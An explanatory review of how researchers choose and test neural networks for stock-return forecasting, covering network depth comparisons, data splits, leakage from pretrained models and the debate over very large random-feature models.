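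Several techniques kept the networks from fitting noise. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights pushed unhelpful ones towards zero. Training took smaller steps as it neared a solution, and stopped when errors in the validation period began to rise, even if those in the training period were still falling. Another technique rescaled the numbers entering each hidden unit to a common mean and spread, and the final forecasts were averages across networks trained with different seeds. The validation period was used to control how closely each network fitted the data, but not to choose the number of layers.

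The table gives the out-of-sample R² of each architecture, in percent, for 1987 to 2016. The parameter counts follow from the numbers of inputs and units.

| Units in each hidden layer | Parameters | Monthly, all stocks | Monthly, largest 1,000 | Monthly, smallest 1,000 | Yearly, all stocks | Yearly, largest 1,000 | Yearly, smallest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 29,505 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 2.64 | 2.77 | 4.37 |
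| 32, 16 | 30,017 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 2.70 | 4.24 | 3.72 |
| 32, 16, 8 | 30,145 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 3.40 | 4.73 | 5.17 |
| 32, 16, 8, 4 | 30,177 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 3.60 | 4.91 | 5.01 |
| 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 | 30,185 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 2.79 | 4.86 | 3.58 |

The networks differ in depth but have nearly the same number of parameters. About 98% of the parameters connect the inputs to the first layer, and going from one layer to five adds only 680. We therefore learn little from the comparison about whether a much wider network would do better.

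### Are three layers best?

Gu and colleagues conclude that performance peaks at three layers. This is true of monthly forecasts for all stocks together, but yearly forecasts peak at four. Among the smallest stocks, four layers perform best for monthly forecasts and three for yearly ones.

The differences are also small compared with the noise, so thirty years of returns on thousands of stocks were not enough to show which of these five networks is best. Across all pairs of networks, the largest test statistic for a difference in monthly forecast errors was 1.04, below the usual threshold of 1.96. The three-layer network beat the one-layer network by 0.07 percentage points, with a test statistic of 0.59, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.12 points.

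The ranking also comes from the test period. The paper reports all five results, so a reader can see that the choice makes little difference, but an investor in 1987 could not have used results from 1987 to 2016 to choose three layers. The five monthly R² values average 0.37%, so if the networks were equally good, using the highest as the headline figure would overstate R² by only about 0.03 percentage points. Even the lowest, 0.33%, was above the 0.27% of the best linear method, although that difference was not statistically significant either.

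A bigger problem arises when later researchers treat three layers as the settled choice. Lai reports that Doron Avramov and colleagues took the three-layer network and examined its portfolios from 1987 to 2017. Almost all of those years were among those used to pick that network as the best. Which network is best also depends on the measure. *The Hidden Structure of the Factor Zoo* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares portfolios rather than R², and so describes the four-layer network of Gu and colleagues as their best.

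### Choosing on the earliest data

Liu and colleagues tried to keep the test period out of their own choice. They used a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, which replaces the fixed ReLU rule with curves fitted to the data. With one hidden layer, its forecast is

$$\text{forecast} = \sum_{q=1}^{Q}\Phi_q\Big(\sum_{p}\phi_{q,p}(z_p)\Big)$$

The network has 760 inputs, built from 152 company characteristics and four economy-wide variables. Each input *z* passes through its own curve φ on the way to each of *Q* hidden units. Each unit adds the results and passes the total through another curve Φ.

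The researchers compared 25 architectures on data from 1957 to 1986 and tested the chosen one on data from 1987 to 2023. They preferred a single layer of eight hidden units because its long-short portfolio had a high Sharpe ratio and a Bayesian comparison suggested that the portfolio's returns contained information missing from the other portfolios. They set the penalty and the fineness of the curves separately, using a fifth of each estimation sample.

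Over the test period, the chosen network's portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 1.38 when weighted by company size. The results for other architectures suggest that the exact width mattered little but that too much depth was disastrous:

| Units in each hidden layer | Sharpe ratio, weighted by size | Sharpe ratio, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.46 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 1.49 |
| 8 (chosen) | 1.38 | 1.68 |
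| 16 | 1.17 | 1.65 |
| 8, 4 | 1.34 | 1.61 |
| 16, 8 | 1.33 | 1.58 |
| 8, 4, 2 | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| 32, 16, 8 | −0.28 | −0.24 |

The network chosen early also came first later on, which is reassuring, but each ratio has a standard error of about 0.17, so luck probably helped it beat its closest rivals. The Sharpe ratios for 1957 to 1986 came from the same returns used to fit the networks, so choosing by them could have favored networks that overfit. This did not lead to a bad choice here, but comparing the 25 architectures on a held-out part of those 30 years would have been safer.

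A researcher in 2026 also cannot choose a network using only what was known in 1986. Many of the 152 characteristics became known through studies of later returns, and the authors modelled much of their procedure on that of Gu and colleagues. Choosing on early data therefore removes the selection bias from comparing these 25 architectures, but not the bias from decades of earlier research.

In the same paper, Liu and colleagues also made a choice using the test period. They ranked the eight hidden units by the size of their fitted coefficients and found that forecasts from the first three alone gave Sharpe ratios of 1.43 and 1.78, compared with 1.38 and 1.68 for all eight. The ranking used no test returns, but they decided to stop at three based on the Sharpe ratios from 1987 to 2023 and a Bayesian comparison of all 255 possible subsets over the same years. The eight-unit results are therefore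 better evidence of what an investor could have expected, even though their Sharpe ratios are slightly lower.

### Reporting every design

A researcher who wants to know whether deeper networks forecast better can compare averages across many networks without picking the best one. In *Residual Learning in Empirical Asset Pricing*, Peng and Wang (2026) specified 74 combinations of width and depth in advance, with up to 20 hidden layers. They trained four kinds of network in every combination, for a total of 296 designs, and averaged ten seeds for each design. They reported average results for shallow, medium and deep networks.

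Two of the four kinds have shortcuts between layers. In an ordinary network each layer replaces the previous layer's results *h* with new ones. With a shortcut, it adds a correction *g* to them:

$$h_d = h_{d-1} + g_d(h_{d-1})$$

If the extra layer has nothing useful to add, training can bring the correction close to zero and keep what the shallower network had found. An ordinary layer would have to learn to copy its inputs, which is harder. Peng and Wang added shortcuts both to the plain design of Gu and colleagues and to a version that they had tailored to financial data. These are the average Sharpe ratios of the size-weighted long-short portfolios from 1987 to 2023:

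| Hidden layers | Combinations | Plain | Plain with shortcuts | Tailored | Tailored with shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 14 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.84 | 1.92 |
| 6–10 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.47 | 1.94 |
| 11–20 | 40 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 2.07 |

Deeper networks did worse without shortcuts, much as Gu and colleagues had found. With shortcuts, added depth left the plain networks' performance about the same and slightly improved the tailored ones. The tailored network with shortcuts beat the one without in all 40 deep combinations. This result is too consistent to come from picking one architecture that happened to do well, so the peak at three layers probably reflects the difficulty of training deep networks without shortcuts more than it reflects anything about stock returns.

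The averages leave out many deep plain networks that collapsed and gave every stock the same forecast. An investor can't form a portfolio from identical forecasts, so Peng and Wang excluded these networks. Only 19 of the 40 deep combinations allowed a comparison between the plain networks with and without shortcuts. The 0.82 in the table therefore makes deep plain networks look better than they were, since an investor in 1987 would not have known which ones would collapse.

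Reporting every depth also does not address any selection bias in the choices that all the designs share. Among networks with one to five layers, tailoring alone raised the average Sharpe ratio from 0.94 to 1.84, without extra depth or shortcuts. Peng and Wang changed how the network rescales its numbers, the rule inside the hidden units and the type of penalty after comparing the methods of earlier papers on stocks, options and bonds. One of those papers is by Gu and colleagues, and its test period lies almost entirely within Peng and Wang's. The 296 designs show that the benefit of shortcuts is robust, but they are much weaker evidence that an investor starting in 1987 would have chosen the tailored design.

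### A separate network for each stock

All the networks so far in this comparison of depths learn from thousands of stocks at once. Lai instead trained separate networks of five depths for each of 420 large US companies, 2,100 networks in total. Their inputs were the returns on 182 portfolios, and Lai refitted them every year. The first training period ran from 1957 to January 2003, the validation period from then to 2012, and the test period from 2013 to 2021. Lai used each company's validation returns to guide its networks' settings and determine when to stop training them.

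This leaves very little data for each decision. The first validation period has 119 monthly returns. Over that many months, the correlation between a worthless forecast and actual returns has a standard error of about 0.09, while an R² of 0.4% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.06. For a single stock, a setting with forecasting ability would therefore often score worse than one without any. The two-layer version has about 6,800 parameters for 553 training months, so its performance depends heavily on the penalty and on stopping training at the right time.

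Two layers did best on average in the test period. The average R², measured against each stock's average past return, was 1.8% for one layer, 4.5% for two, 3.7% for three, 1.1% for four and −0.2% for five. But results varied between stocks, with R² ranging from −181% to 53% for two layers, and Lai found no significant difference between two and three layers. The architecture that ranked first in Gu and colleagues' study averaged −30% with three layers, though Lai gave it the inputs from that study, so depth is not the only difference.

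The preference for two layers, like the peak at three, comes from the test period. The choice of stocks adds survivorship bias, because Lai required complete data throughout the test years. The best depth changed again when Lai turned the forecasts into trades. With a fixed trading cost of 0.5%, an equally weighted portfolio did best with two layers, at a Sharpe ratio of 0.92. When Lai instead charged 0.2% of the amount traded, five layers came first with 0.86. The five-layer networks' forecasts led to hardly any trades, and simply holding the 420 stocks gave 0.85.

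## Dividing the data between training, choosing and testing

Lai ranked network depths by results from the test period, as did Gu and colleagues. To avoid this, a forecaster has to decide beforehand which years to use for training, choosing and testing the network. The forecaster also has to keep later information out of earlier forecasts.

### Splits that follow the calendar

The simplest arrangement is a fixed split. The forecaster trains the candidate networks and chooses one, then uses it unchanged for the whole test period. This takes little computing, but by the end of a 30-year test period the data used to train and choose the network are decades old.

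Walk-forward evaluation is closer to what an investor would do. The forecaster trains and chooses a network using data up to some date, forecasts the next year, adds that year to the available data, and repeats until the data ends. The yearly forecasts together make up the test record. The training period can keep growing (an expanding window) or drop its oldest year as each new one is added (a rolling window). An expanding window provides more data, but the oldest years may reflect relationships that no longer hold.

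Gu and colleagues combined an expanding training period with a rolling validation period:

| Year to forecast | Training period | Validation period |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 1957–1974 (18 years) | 1975–1986 |
| 1988 | 1957–1975 (19 years) | 1976–1987 |
| 2000 | 1957–1987 (31 years) | 1988–1999 |
| 2016 | 1957–2003 (47 years) | 2004–2015 |

They refitted once a year, 30 times in all, because monthly refitting would have taken too much computing and most of their inputs change only once a year. They later reused test years for validation and training. For example, they used the returns of 1990 first to test a forecast, then as part of the validation period for the forecasts of 1991 to 2002, and then as part of the training period. This is legitimate because no forecast used returns from its own year or later.

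The drawback is that the training data always end 12 years before the forecast. The weights behind the 2016 forecasts came from returns up to 2003, so the 2008 financial crisis affected only the choice of settings and when training stopped. A shorter validation period would allow training on newer data but make the choice of settings noisier. Refitting the chosen network on both the training and validation periods would also help, but it would leave no unseen data to show when to stop training.

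### Cross-validation, purging and the embargo

With this calendar the forecaster never tests on the first 30 years, whereas cross-validation uses every year for both training and testing. The forecaster cuts the history into, say, five blocks of 12 years, trains a network on four of them, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until each block has been the test block. Every network then trains on 48 years instead of 18, but most of them train partly on data from after the test block. Gu and colleagues avoided cross-validation for this reason.

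Overlapping outcomes cause a further problem. Suppose that at the end of every month a forecaster predicts the return over the next 12 months, and the test block contains the forecasts made from January 1981 to December 1992. The outcome of a training forecast made in June 1980 runs to June 1981, so it shares five months with the first outcome in the test block. A flexible network can learn part of that test outcome from the training data.

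Purging removes every training case whose outcome overlaps an outcome in the test block, which here means the 11 months of forecasts before the block and the 11 after it. An embargo removes more training cases after the block, because their inputs, such as the past year's return, still overlap the last test outcomes. Purging and a six-month embargo together remove 28 of 576 training months, or about 5%. Walk-forward evaluation also needs the gap before the test period, since an investor in January 1981 could not have known a return that ended in June.

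The investment researcher Marcos López de Prado developed purged cross-validation for finance in 2017. A later variant divides the data into blocks and tests on combinations of them. With six blocks, testing on every possible pair gives 15 splits, and the forecaster can assemble their results into five complete test histories. Comparing these histories shows how much the result depends on the split, but they all cover the same years, so they are far from independent tests.

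### What every split gives up

A forecaster would like to train on most of the data, test on most of the data, and never train on the future. Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, proves that no split can do all three. Let α be the share of the history in the smallest training set, β the share that the tests cover, and Λ the largest share that any network trains on from after one of its test dates. Then

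$$\alpha + \beta \le 1 + \Lambda$$

When no network trains on the future (Λ = 0), the share of the history used to train the first tested network and the share used for testing add up to at most one. If the first test comes after a share *p* of the history, that network can have trained on at most *p*, and all tests fall in the remaining 1 − *p*. Gu and colleagues used the first half of their history for fitting and tuning and the second half for testing, so their shares add up to exactly one. Five-block cross-validation reaches 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, but only by training on the future.

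This inequality requires no assumptions about returns, because it only counts dates. Li also limits how much harm the future data can do. If δ is the distance from a test date to the nearest later training date, the expected error changes by at most

$$2M\,b(\delta)$$

where *M* is the largest possible loss on one forecast and *b*(δ) measures how strongly data that far apart still depend on each other. So it matters how close the future data are, and not how much of them there is. This result does require assumptions: losses must have an upper limit, which squared errors on stock returns do not naturally have, and dependence must fade with distance for the limit to be useful.

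Li illustrated the point with 3,000 days of unpredictable, random returns. The model predicted the return over the next 20 days from four moving averages of past returns, by copying the outcome of the most similar training day. The true correlation between forecasts and outcomes was zero.

| Split | Reported correlation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Five folds of randomly shuffled days | 0.318 | 0.012 |
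| Five unbroken blocks | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Five unbroken blocks with purging | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| Walk-forward with a gap | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| Last 20% as the test, with a gap | 0.044 | 0.028 |

Shuffling left almost every test day next to a nearly identical training day. With unbroken blocks, only about 5% of test days were close enough to a boundary to share part of their outcome with a training day, so purging the overlapping training days made little difference. A model that copies its nearest neighbor benefits unusually from such overlaps, and a heavily penalized network would probably show a smaller false correlation.

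Purging and an embargo don't correct for changes in the market. A network trained on data from 2009 to 2016 has learned from the conditions that followed the 2008 crisis, which an investor in 2008 could not have done. Li therefore recommends purged cross-validation for comparing candidates when conditions seem stable, and walk-forward evaluation for any performance figure that a forecaster wants to quote. However, the early rounds of walk-forward evaluation have little training data, so comparisons that use it tend to favor simple models over large ones that would have gained more from extra years.

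### Nested selection

The winner's validation score includes the luck that helped it win, so the forecaster needs other data to judge it. Nested selection keeps the two apart by making the choice again for each test year, using only earlier data:

1. List the candidates and fix the score that will decide between them.
2. Set aside the first test year and everything after it.
3. Train every candidate on part of the earlier data and score it on the rest, with a validation period or purged cross-validation.
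4. Keep the candidate with the best score and record its forecasts for the test year.
5. Add that year to the earlier data and repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next one.
6. Score all the recorded forecasts together, once.

The selected network may have three layers one year and one the next, so the final score measures the whole procedure rather than one network. Investors need this score because they would have had to choose a network in the same way. Gu and colleagues nested the choice of penalty and learning rate. To nest the choice of depth as well, they would have used each validation period to pick one of the five architectures and reported a single combined record.

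Nesting takes a lot of computing. The 1,200 candidates from six ordinary design decisions would need 36,000 training runs over 30 test years, or 180,000 with five-fold cross-validation inside each year. Nesting protects the final score from selection bias only if the forecaster runs the procedure once. Someone who runs it with several lists of candidates and reports the best result is again using the test period to choose.

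### Choosing a model by its test error

A test period can become a validation period even while it is still called a test period. In *Artificial Intelligence Alter Egos*, D'Hondt, De Winne and colleagues (2019) used trading records from 2003 to 2012 to simulate an automated investor for each of about 20,600 customers of a Belgian online broker. Each automated investor could hold cash or any stock or fund that its customer had held in the previous two years.

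To forecast returns, the researchers fitted four models separately to each of 1,076 stocks and funds: two kinds of linear regression, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a network with two hidden layers of ten units. A fifth forecast was the average of the other four. They divided each ten-year window into 70% for training, 20% for tuning and 10% for testing (about 84, 24 and 12 months). For each stock, they then gave the automated investors the forecasts of whichever model had the lowest error in the test months.

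Those 12 months were therefore a second validation period, and the winning models' errors in them would look too small. Networks came first for 40% to 50% of stocks, but their average error was almost the same as that of the penalized linear regression, so for many stocks the choice between the two was probably down to luck.

Whether this inflated the portfolio results depends on when the automated investors traded, which D'Hondt and colleagues do not specify. The investors' returns include selection bias if they traded during the 12 months used to compare the models, but are a fair test of the choice if they traded only after each window ended. The first window ends just before the customers' records begin, which suggests that the investors traded only after each window.

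With stocks alone, the median automated investor beat its customer by 2.9 percentage points a year. Much of this lead came from the financial crisis, when the median automated investor held cash and the median customer lost money at an annual rate of 29%. The median customer had the higher return both before and after the crisis, so even a clean test would depend largely on one episode.

### How a test period wears out

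Suppose a forecaster sees a Sharpe ratio of 0.4 in the test period, adds a layer, sees 0.6 and keeps the layer. The test period has now helped to choose the depth, so its results no longer give an unbiased estimate of later performance. If the forecaster had fixed the list of candidates in advance, they could have corrected for its length. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, point out that this correction doesn't work when each new candidate depends on earlier results. Nobody can list all the candidates that different results would have prompted.

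The same thing happens across a profession. Liu and colleagues knew the results of Gu and colleagues, as did Peng and Wang, and both teams tested their own networks on the same years plus seven more. Even a team that divides its data carefully starts from ideas that already did well in the test years. Up to the end of 2026, there are only three later years of data that none of these studies used.

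Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout, which slows this wear by revealing as little as possible about the test data. The forecaster never sees these data and can only submit questions to a program. A question must be about an average of numbers between zero and one, such as the share of forecasts that got the direction of the return right. The program calculates this average on the training data and on the holdout, and answers

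$$\text{answer} = \begin{cases} \text{training average} & \text{if the two differ by less than } T + \text{noise} \\ \text{holdout average} + \text{noise} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *T* is a small threshold, such as 0.01. If the candidate has not overfitted, the forecaster learns only that the training figure was about right. If it has, the program gives a slightly blurred holdout figure and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget is gone, it stops answering. The random noise prevents the forecaster from working out the details of the holdout from many small changes.

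For *n* independent observations, the number of questions can grow exponentially with *n* if the number of overfitted candidates grows more slowly than *n*². These guarantees require far more data than stock markets provide. By the paper's formula, answering 100 questions to within 0.1, with 95% probability and a budget of ten overfitted candidates, requires about 14 million independent observations. The formula is conservative and the method may work with fewer, but 30 years contain only 360 months, and stocks move together within a month, so their returns are not independent. The Sharpe ratio is also not the kind of simple average the method allows.

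*The Generic Holdout* (2018), a later proposal, raises another objection, that a researcher who explores freely may propose so many bad hypotheses that the reusable holdout soon becomes unusable. This is a danger with large networks, which nearly always fit their training data better than new data. A forecaster could reduce this danger by giving the program the validation data in place of the training data, which the guarantee allows. A simpler precaution is to leave the last few years of data untouched until the choice is final, and to record every time anyone looks at them.

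### Leakage from ordinary data

Leakage can occur when forecasters prepare the inputs. Networks train better when all inputs have a similar scale, so forecasters often subtract each input's average and divide by its standard deviation. If they calculate both over the whole history, a volatility figure from 1990 will look low partly because of the crisis in 2008. They can avoid this by using only data available at the time of each forecast. The monthly ranks used by Gu and colleagues meet this condition.

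Investors see company accounts only after a delay, so forecasts have to allow for that delay when using them. Gu and colleagues imposed a six-month delay, under which accounts for the year to December 2015 first entered the forecast for July 2016. To avoid survivorship bias, a forecaster also has to rebuild the list of companies as it stood on each date, including those that later failed.

These details can change a study's conclusion. Nikolopoulos contrasts a 2023 study by Jules van Binsbergen and colleagues, which reported gains from machine-learning signals, with 2025 work in which such gains often disappeared once the researchers used only information available at each date.

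Nikolopoulos also proposes checking for leakage by running the complete procedure, from preparing the inputs to simulating the trades, on artificial returns that offer no real profit. Some of these series imitate features of real markets, such as calm and turbulent spells. If the procedure still finds unusually good strategies in its walk-forward tests, something in it is faulty. This check can catch a scaling error or a trade dated one day too early, but not the omission of bankrupt companies from a database of real ones.

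### Leakage through pretrained models

Since the early 2020s, many forecasters have used models that someone else trained on a huge collection of data. Language models turn news into a forecast or a score, and time-series models continue a sequence of numbers. If the training data extend past the forecast date, the model's weights may contain information from after that date, and the forecaster cannot remove it by splitting their own data.

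*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a July 2020 headline, "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients". A later language model's training data probably includes both this headline and the next day's reports of how the shares reacted, so when asked to forecast the reaction, the model may reproduce what was reported.

Comparing models whose training data end at different dates is one way to measure the effect. *DatedGPT* (2026) makes this comparison for portfolios based on language models' reading of news. Letting the training data run past the forecast dates raised the Sharpe ratio from 3.37 to 3.52 for one model, from 3.20 to 3.65 for another and from 0.86 to 1.46 for a third. A fourth, weaker model did not improve.

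In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) weakened the part of a language model's answer that seems to come from remembered outcomes, without retraining the model. This cut average backtest returns by 67% for the most affected of five models in years that the training data covered. In 2025, which came after the training data, the results of the three larger models barely changed, so the method probably did not work simply by making them worse at forecasting. But the test covered only five very large companies.

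Time-series models gave a different result. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used five models that exist in yearly versions, each trained from scratch on data up to the end of a particular year. For every forecast, it compared the version whose data ended the previous December with versions whose data ran one, two and three years further. When models trained on US returns forecast the US market, the later versions had larger errors in 18 of 20 combinations of model and forecast horizon. The median difference was 5.9% of the error from forecasting the historical average. Portfolios based on the later versions also did worse, by a median of 1.8 percentage points a year after adjusting for risk.

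Adding one more year of training data from before the forecast date slightly reduced the average error, but adding the forecast year itself raised it. Chen and colleagues suggest that relationships learned from later years may fit earlier markets less well. Memorization probably matters less here than in language models, because a time-series model receives only numbers, with no headline or company name to link them to a particular event. Among models trained on returns from around the world, though, the later versions usually had slightly smaller errors for the US market.

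A forecaster therefore cannot assume that this kind of leakage always improves backtest results, or correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. It is safer to choose a model whose training data end before the test period, or to move the test period to after the model's training data end. The second option leaves very little data to test on. If a model's training data run to the end of 2025, a forecaster in December 2026 has 11 months of clean returns, which give an annual Sharpe ratio with a standard error of about one.

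## Choosing between small and very large networks

Statisticians have long advised forecasters to use as few parameters as they can. George Box and Gwilym Jenkins's textbook, quoted in Kelly, Malamud and Zhou's lecture slides *The Virtue of Complexity*, recommends "the smallest possible number of parameters for adequate representations". Kelly, Malamud and Zhou think this is bad advice for stock returns. Their paper *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2022, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024) argues that once a model has more parameters than observations, adding still more improves its expected results, so forecasters should use the largest model they can compute.

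Gu and colleagues fitted five architectures, each with about 30,000 parameters, to a far larger number of monthly stock returns. Kelly and colleagues fitted up to 12,000 parameters to 12 monthly returns.

Kelly and colleagues start with a model that has exactly as many parameters as months of data. Only one set of weights fits the past returns perfectly, and those weights are usually so large that the forecasts swing wildly. With more parameters, countless sets of weights fit perfectly, and the forecaster can choose the smallest weights, which gives steadier forecasts. A larger model can also come closer to the true relationship between predictors and returns, whatever its shape. Kelly and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, these benefits outweigh the drawbacks of estimating so many parameters, and that a well-chosen penalty on large weights helps further.

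### A hidden layer with random weights

Their model is a network with one hidden layer whose weights are random and never trained. Each pair of hidden units takes a random weighted sum of the predictors *x* and passes it through a sine and a cosine:

$$s_{2i-1} = \sin(\gamma\,\omega_i' x), \qquad s_{2i} = \cos(\gamma\,\omega_i' x), \qquad \text{forecast} = \sum_{p=1}^{P} b_p s_p$$

The weights ω come from a normal distribution, and γ, which Kelly and colleagues set to 2, controls how sharply the units respond. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced these units, called random Fourier features, in 2007. Only the output weights *b* depend on past returns. The forecaster chooses them by ridge regression, which minimizes the average squared error plus a penalty, *z* times the sum of the squared weights. If there are more features than months, then as *z* approaches zero the weights approach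 the ridgeless solution, which has the smallest sum of squares of all the weights that fit the past returns perfectly. Adding features makes the network larger without giving it any new information.

Kelly and colleagues used 15 standard predictors of the US market's return, including the dividend-price ratio, inflation, interest rates and the previous month's return, with data from 1926 to 2020. Each month they fitted the network to the latest 12 months of data, forecast the next month's return and took a position in the market proportional to the forecast. They varied the number of features from one to 12,000 and the penalty from 0.001 to 1,000.

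The strategy's volatility spiked at around 12 features and then fell as the number of features grew, while its Sharpe ratio rose to about 0.4. Its alpha, the average return that its market exposure does not explain, had a t-statistic of 2.9. The strategy cut its holdings before 14 of the 15 recessions in the test years.

A Sharpe ratio of 0.4 is unimpressive on its own. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* and found that holding the market gave 0.51. The strategy's value lies in its alpha. Its information ratio, which is alpha divided by the volatility not explained by the market, was about 0.3. An investor who knew the best mix of the strategy and the market in advance could have reached a Sharpe ratio of about √(0.51² + 0.3²) = 0.59.

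### The forecast as a sum of past returns

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, asks how anyone could learn this much from 12 months of noisy returns, and concludes that the network did not. The argument begins with some algebra. Let *S* be a table with one row of features for each of the *T* past months, and *r* the returns that followed. The smallest weights that satisfy *Sb* = *r* are *b* = *S*′(*SS*′)⁻¹*r*. If the current features are *s*, the forecast is

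$$s'b = \underbrace{s'S'(SS')^{-1}}_{w'}\, r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_T r_T$$

The forecast is therefore a weighted sum of the past *T* returns, and the weights *w* depend only on the predictors. They contain products of one month's features with another's, and with thousands of random features these products come close, apart from a scale factor that cancels, to

$$k(x, x^*) = e^{-\frac{\gamma^2}{2}\lVert x - x^*\rVert^2}$$

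This measure of similarity equals one if the predictors had the same values in both months and falls towards zero as they differ more.

Suppose there are three past months. Predictors such as the dividend-price ratio change slowly, so let months one apart have a similarity of 0.5, months two apart 0.4 and months three apart 0.3. Then

$$w = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5 & 0.4\\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5\\ 0.4 & 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.4\\0.3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.39\\0.18\\0.06\end{pmatrix}$$

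with the latest month first. If the returns were +3%, −1% and +2%, the forecast is 1.1%. This resembles momentum, the strategy of buying what has recently risen, with the most weight on the latest return.

If the variance of the predictors doubles, the squared distances also double, and every similarity is squared. The weights fall to 0.22, 0.10 and 0.03, and the forecast falls to 0.6%. The strategy holds a little over half as much of the market as before, even though the returns are the same. It reduces its positions whenever the predictors become volatile, as they tend to do around recessions.

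The example also shows that the network cannot pick up an alternating pattern. If the latest three returns were +3%, −3% and +3%, it forecasts +0.8%, though someone looking for a pattern might expect a fall.

Any linear regression with fixed inputs forecasts with a weighted sum of past returns, so a forecast of this form does not by itself prove that the model learned nothing. With decades of data, the method would find earlier months with conditions like today's and forecast from what happened next, which Nagel considers sensible. But when it has only 12 months of data, the most similar months are nearly always the most recent, so the weights look like a momentum strategy whether or not momentum predicts returns.

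Kelly and colleagues also divided each feature by its standard deviation within the window, so the similarity formula does not hold exactly for their network. In *High-Dimensional Learning in Finance*, Fallahgoul (2025) finds that this causes average errors of more than 40% in the formula. Nagel has no exact replacement, but forecasts from a slightly adjusted version had a correlation of 0.93 with the network's.

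### Reversed returns and scrambled predictors

Nagel used the algebra to construct a simple strategy. It weights the last 12 returns, from 12/78 for the latest down to 1/78 for the oldest, and divides the weighted sum by the average variance of the predictors. Nagel then compared this strategy with the 12,000-feature network on the real data and on two artificial versions of it. The table gives information ratios, with the t-statistics of alpha in brackets.

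| Data | 12,000 random features | Momentum scaled by volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Actual returns and predictors | 0.26 (2.4) | 0.39 (3.7) |
| Returns altered to reverse | −0.19 (−1.8) | −0.43 (−4.1) |
| Predictors scrambled | 0.23 (2.2) | 0.39 (3.7) |

For the second row, Nagel added a random shock to each month's return and subtracted a fifth of each of the previous two months' shocks, so that returns tended to reverse. The network still bet on momentum and lost money. It is not surprising that it missed the reversals, since the correlation between successive returns was only about −0.1 and 12 months are far too few to detect that. But if it had learned momentum from the real returns, it should not have bet on momentum just as strongly here.

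For the third row, Nagel randomly flipped the sign of each monthly shock to each predictor. This removed most of the information about whether, say, a rising dividend-price ratio is good for returns, but kept the predictors as persistent and volatile as before. The network did almost as well with these altered predictors as with the real ones. The test doesn't show whether the network learned something from the volatility itself, which the flips left unchanged.

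On the real data, controlling for the simple strategy reduced the network's alpha by about two-thirds and its t-statistic to 0.9. The remaining third could be noise or something the simple strategy misses.

### Kelly and Malamud's defense

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (2025), Kelly and Malamud reply that the criticisms have little bearing on the original paper's theory or findings. One of their arguments, as Guo and colleagues report it, is that Nagel derived the momentum strategy from the network's results. Nobody was scaling market momentum by the variance of these 15 predictors beforehand, and the original paper had already shown that ordinary momentum does not explain the results. This is a good argument that large models are useful, since an investor who ran the network would have had a profitable strategy that no one had yet written down. It doesn't explain why the network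 applied the same strategy to returns that reversed.

Kelly and Malamud also tested the network with artificial predictors that were as persistent as the real ones but had constant volatility. The network's advantage disappeared, so it depends on some property of the real predictors. Nagel argues that this property is their changing volatility, which the artificial predictors lacked. The two tests are consistent, and together they suggest that the network used the predictors' volatility, but not that it learned how to do so from past returns.

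Researchers also disagree about how much a network can learn from 12 months of data. Nagel calculates what a network could achieve if returns depended on 12,000 independent predictors and the forecaster knew all of them. Twelve monthly observations give information about the true weights in only 12 of 12,000 possible directions. The expected annual Sharpe ratio is 0.017 with a realistic amount of noise and only about 0.10 with none. Fallahgoul similarly concludes, using a different method, that reliable learning with 12,000 features and a true R² of 2–3% would take more than 25 to 30 years of data.

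Kelly and Malamud respond by separating nominal complexity, the number of features per observation, from effective complexity. As Kılıç (2025) summarizes their position in *Virtue or Mirage?*, a Federal Reserve working paper revised in June 2026, performance depends on how strong the signal is and whether it lies in the directions in which the features vary most. This is a serious objection to Nagel's calculation, because 12,000 functions of 15 slow-moving variables are very different from 12,000 independent predictors. Fallahgoul's limit also concerns what a method can guarantee in the worst case, and the true relationship may be easier to learn. Neither point shows that it is easy enough to learn from a year of data.

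Nagel reports that Álvaro Cartea, Qi Jin and Yuantao Shi showed in 2025 that measurement errors in the predictors can also limit the benefit of complexity. Extra random features are functions of the same mismeasured inputs, so they cannot correct the errors.

### Averaging over draws and leaving out the intercept

Each draw of random weights gives a different network. Kelly and colleagues calculated a Sharpe ratio for each of 1,000 draws and averaged the ratios. Jonathan Berk objected in 2023 that no investor could have earned this average. In 2025 Daniel Buncic instead averaged the forecasts and calculated one Sharpe ratio from the averaged forecast, and performance no longer rose with the number of features.

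Kelly and Malamud answer that averaging the forecasts of many small networks creates a large one. This is literally true of random features, because the average of 1,000 networks with two features each is one network with 2,000 features and some restrictions on its output weights. Buncic's small models, once averaged, were therefore a large network. For very large networks, the choice of random draw matters little, since Nagel found that networks with 12,000 features hardly differed from one draw to the next.

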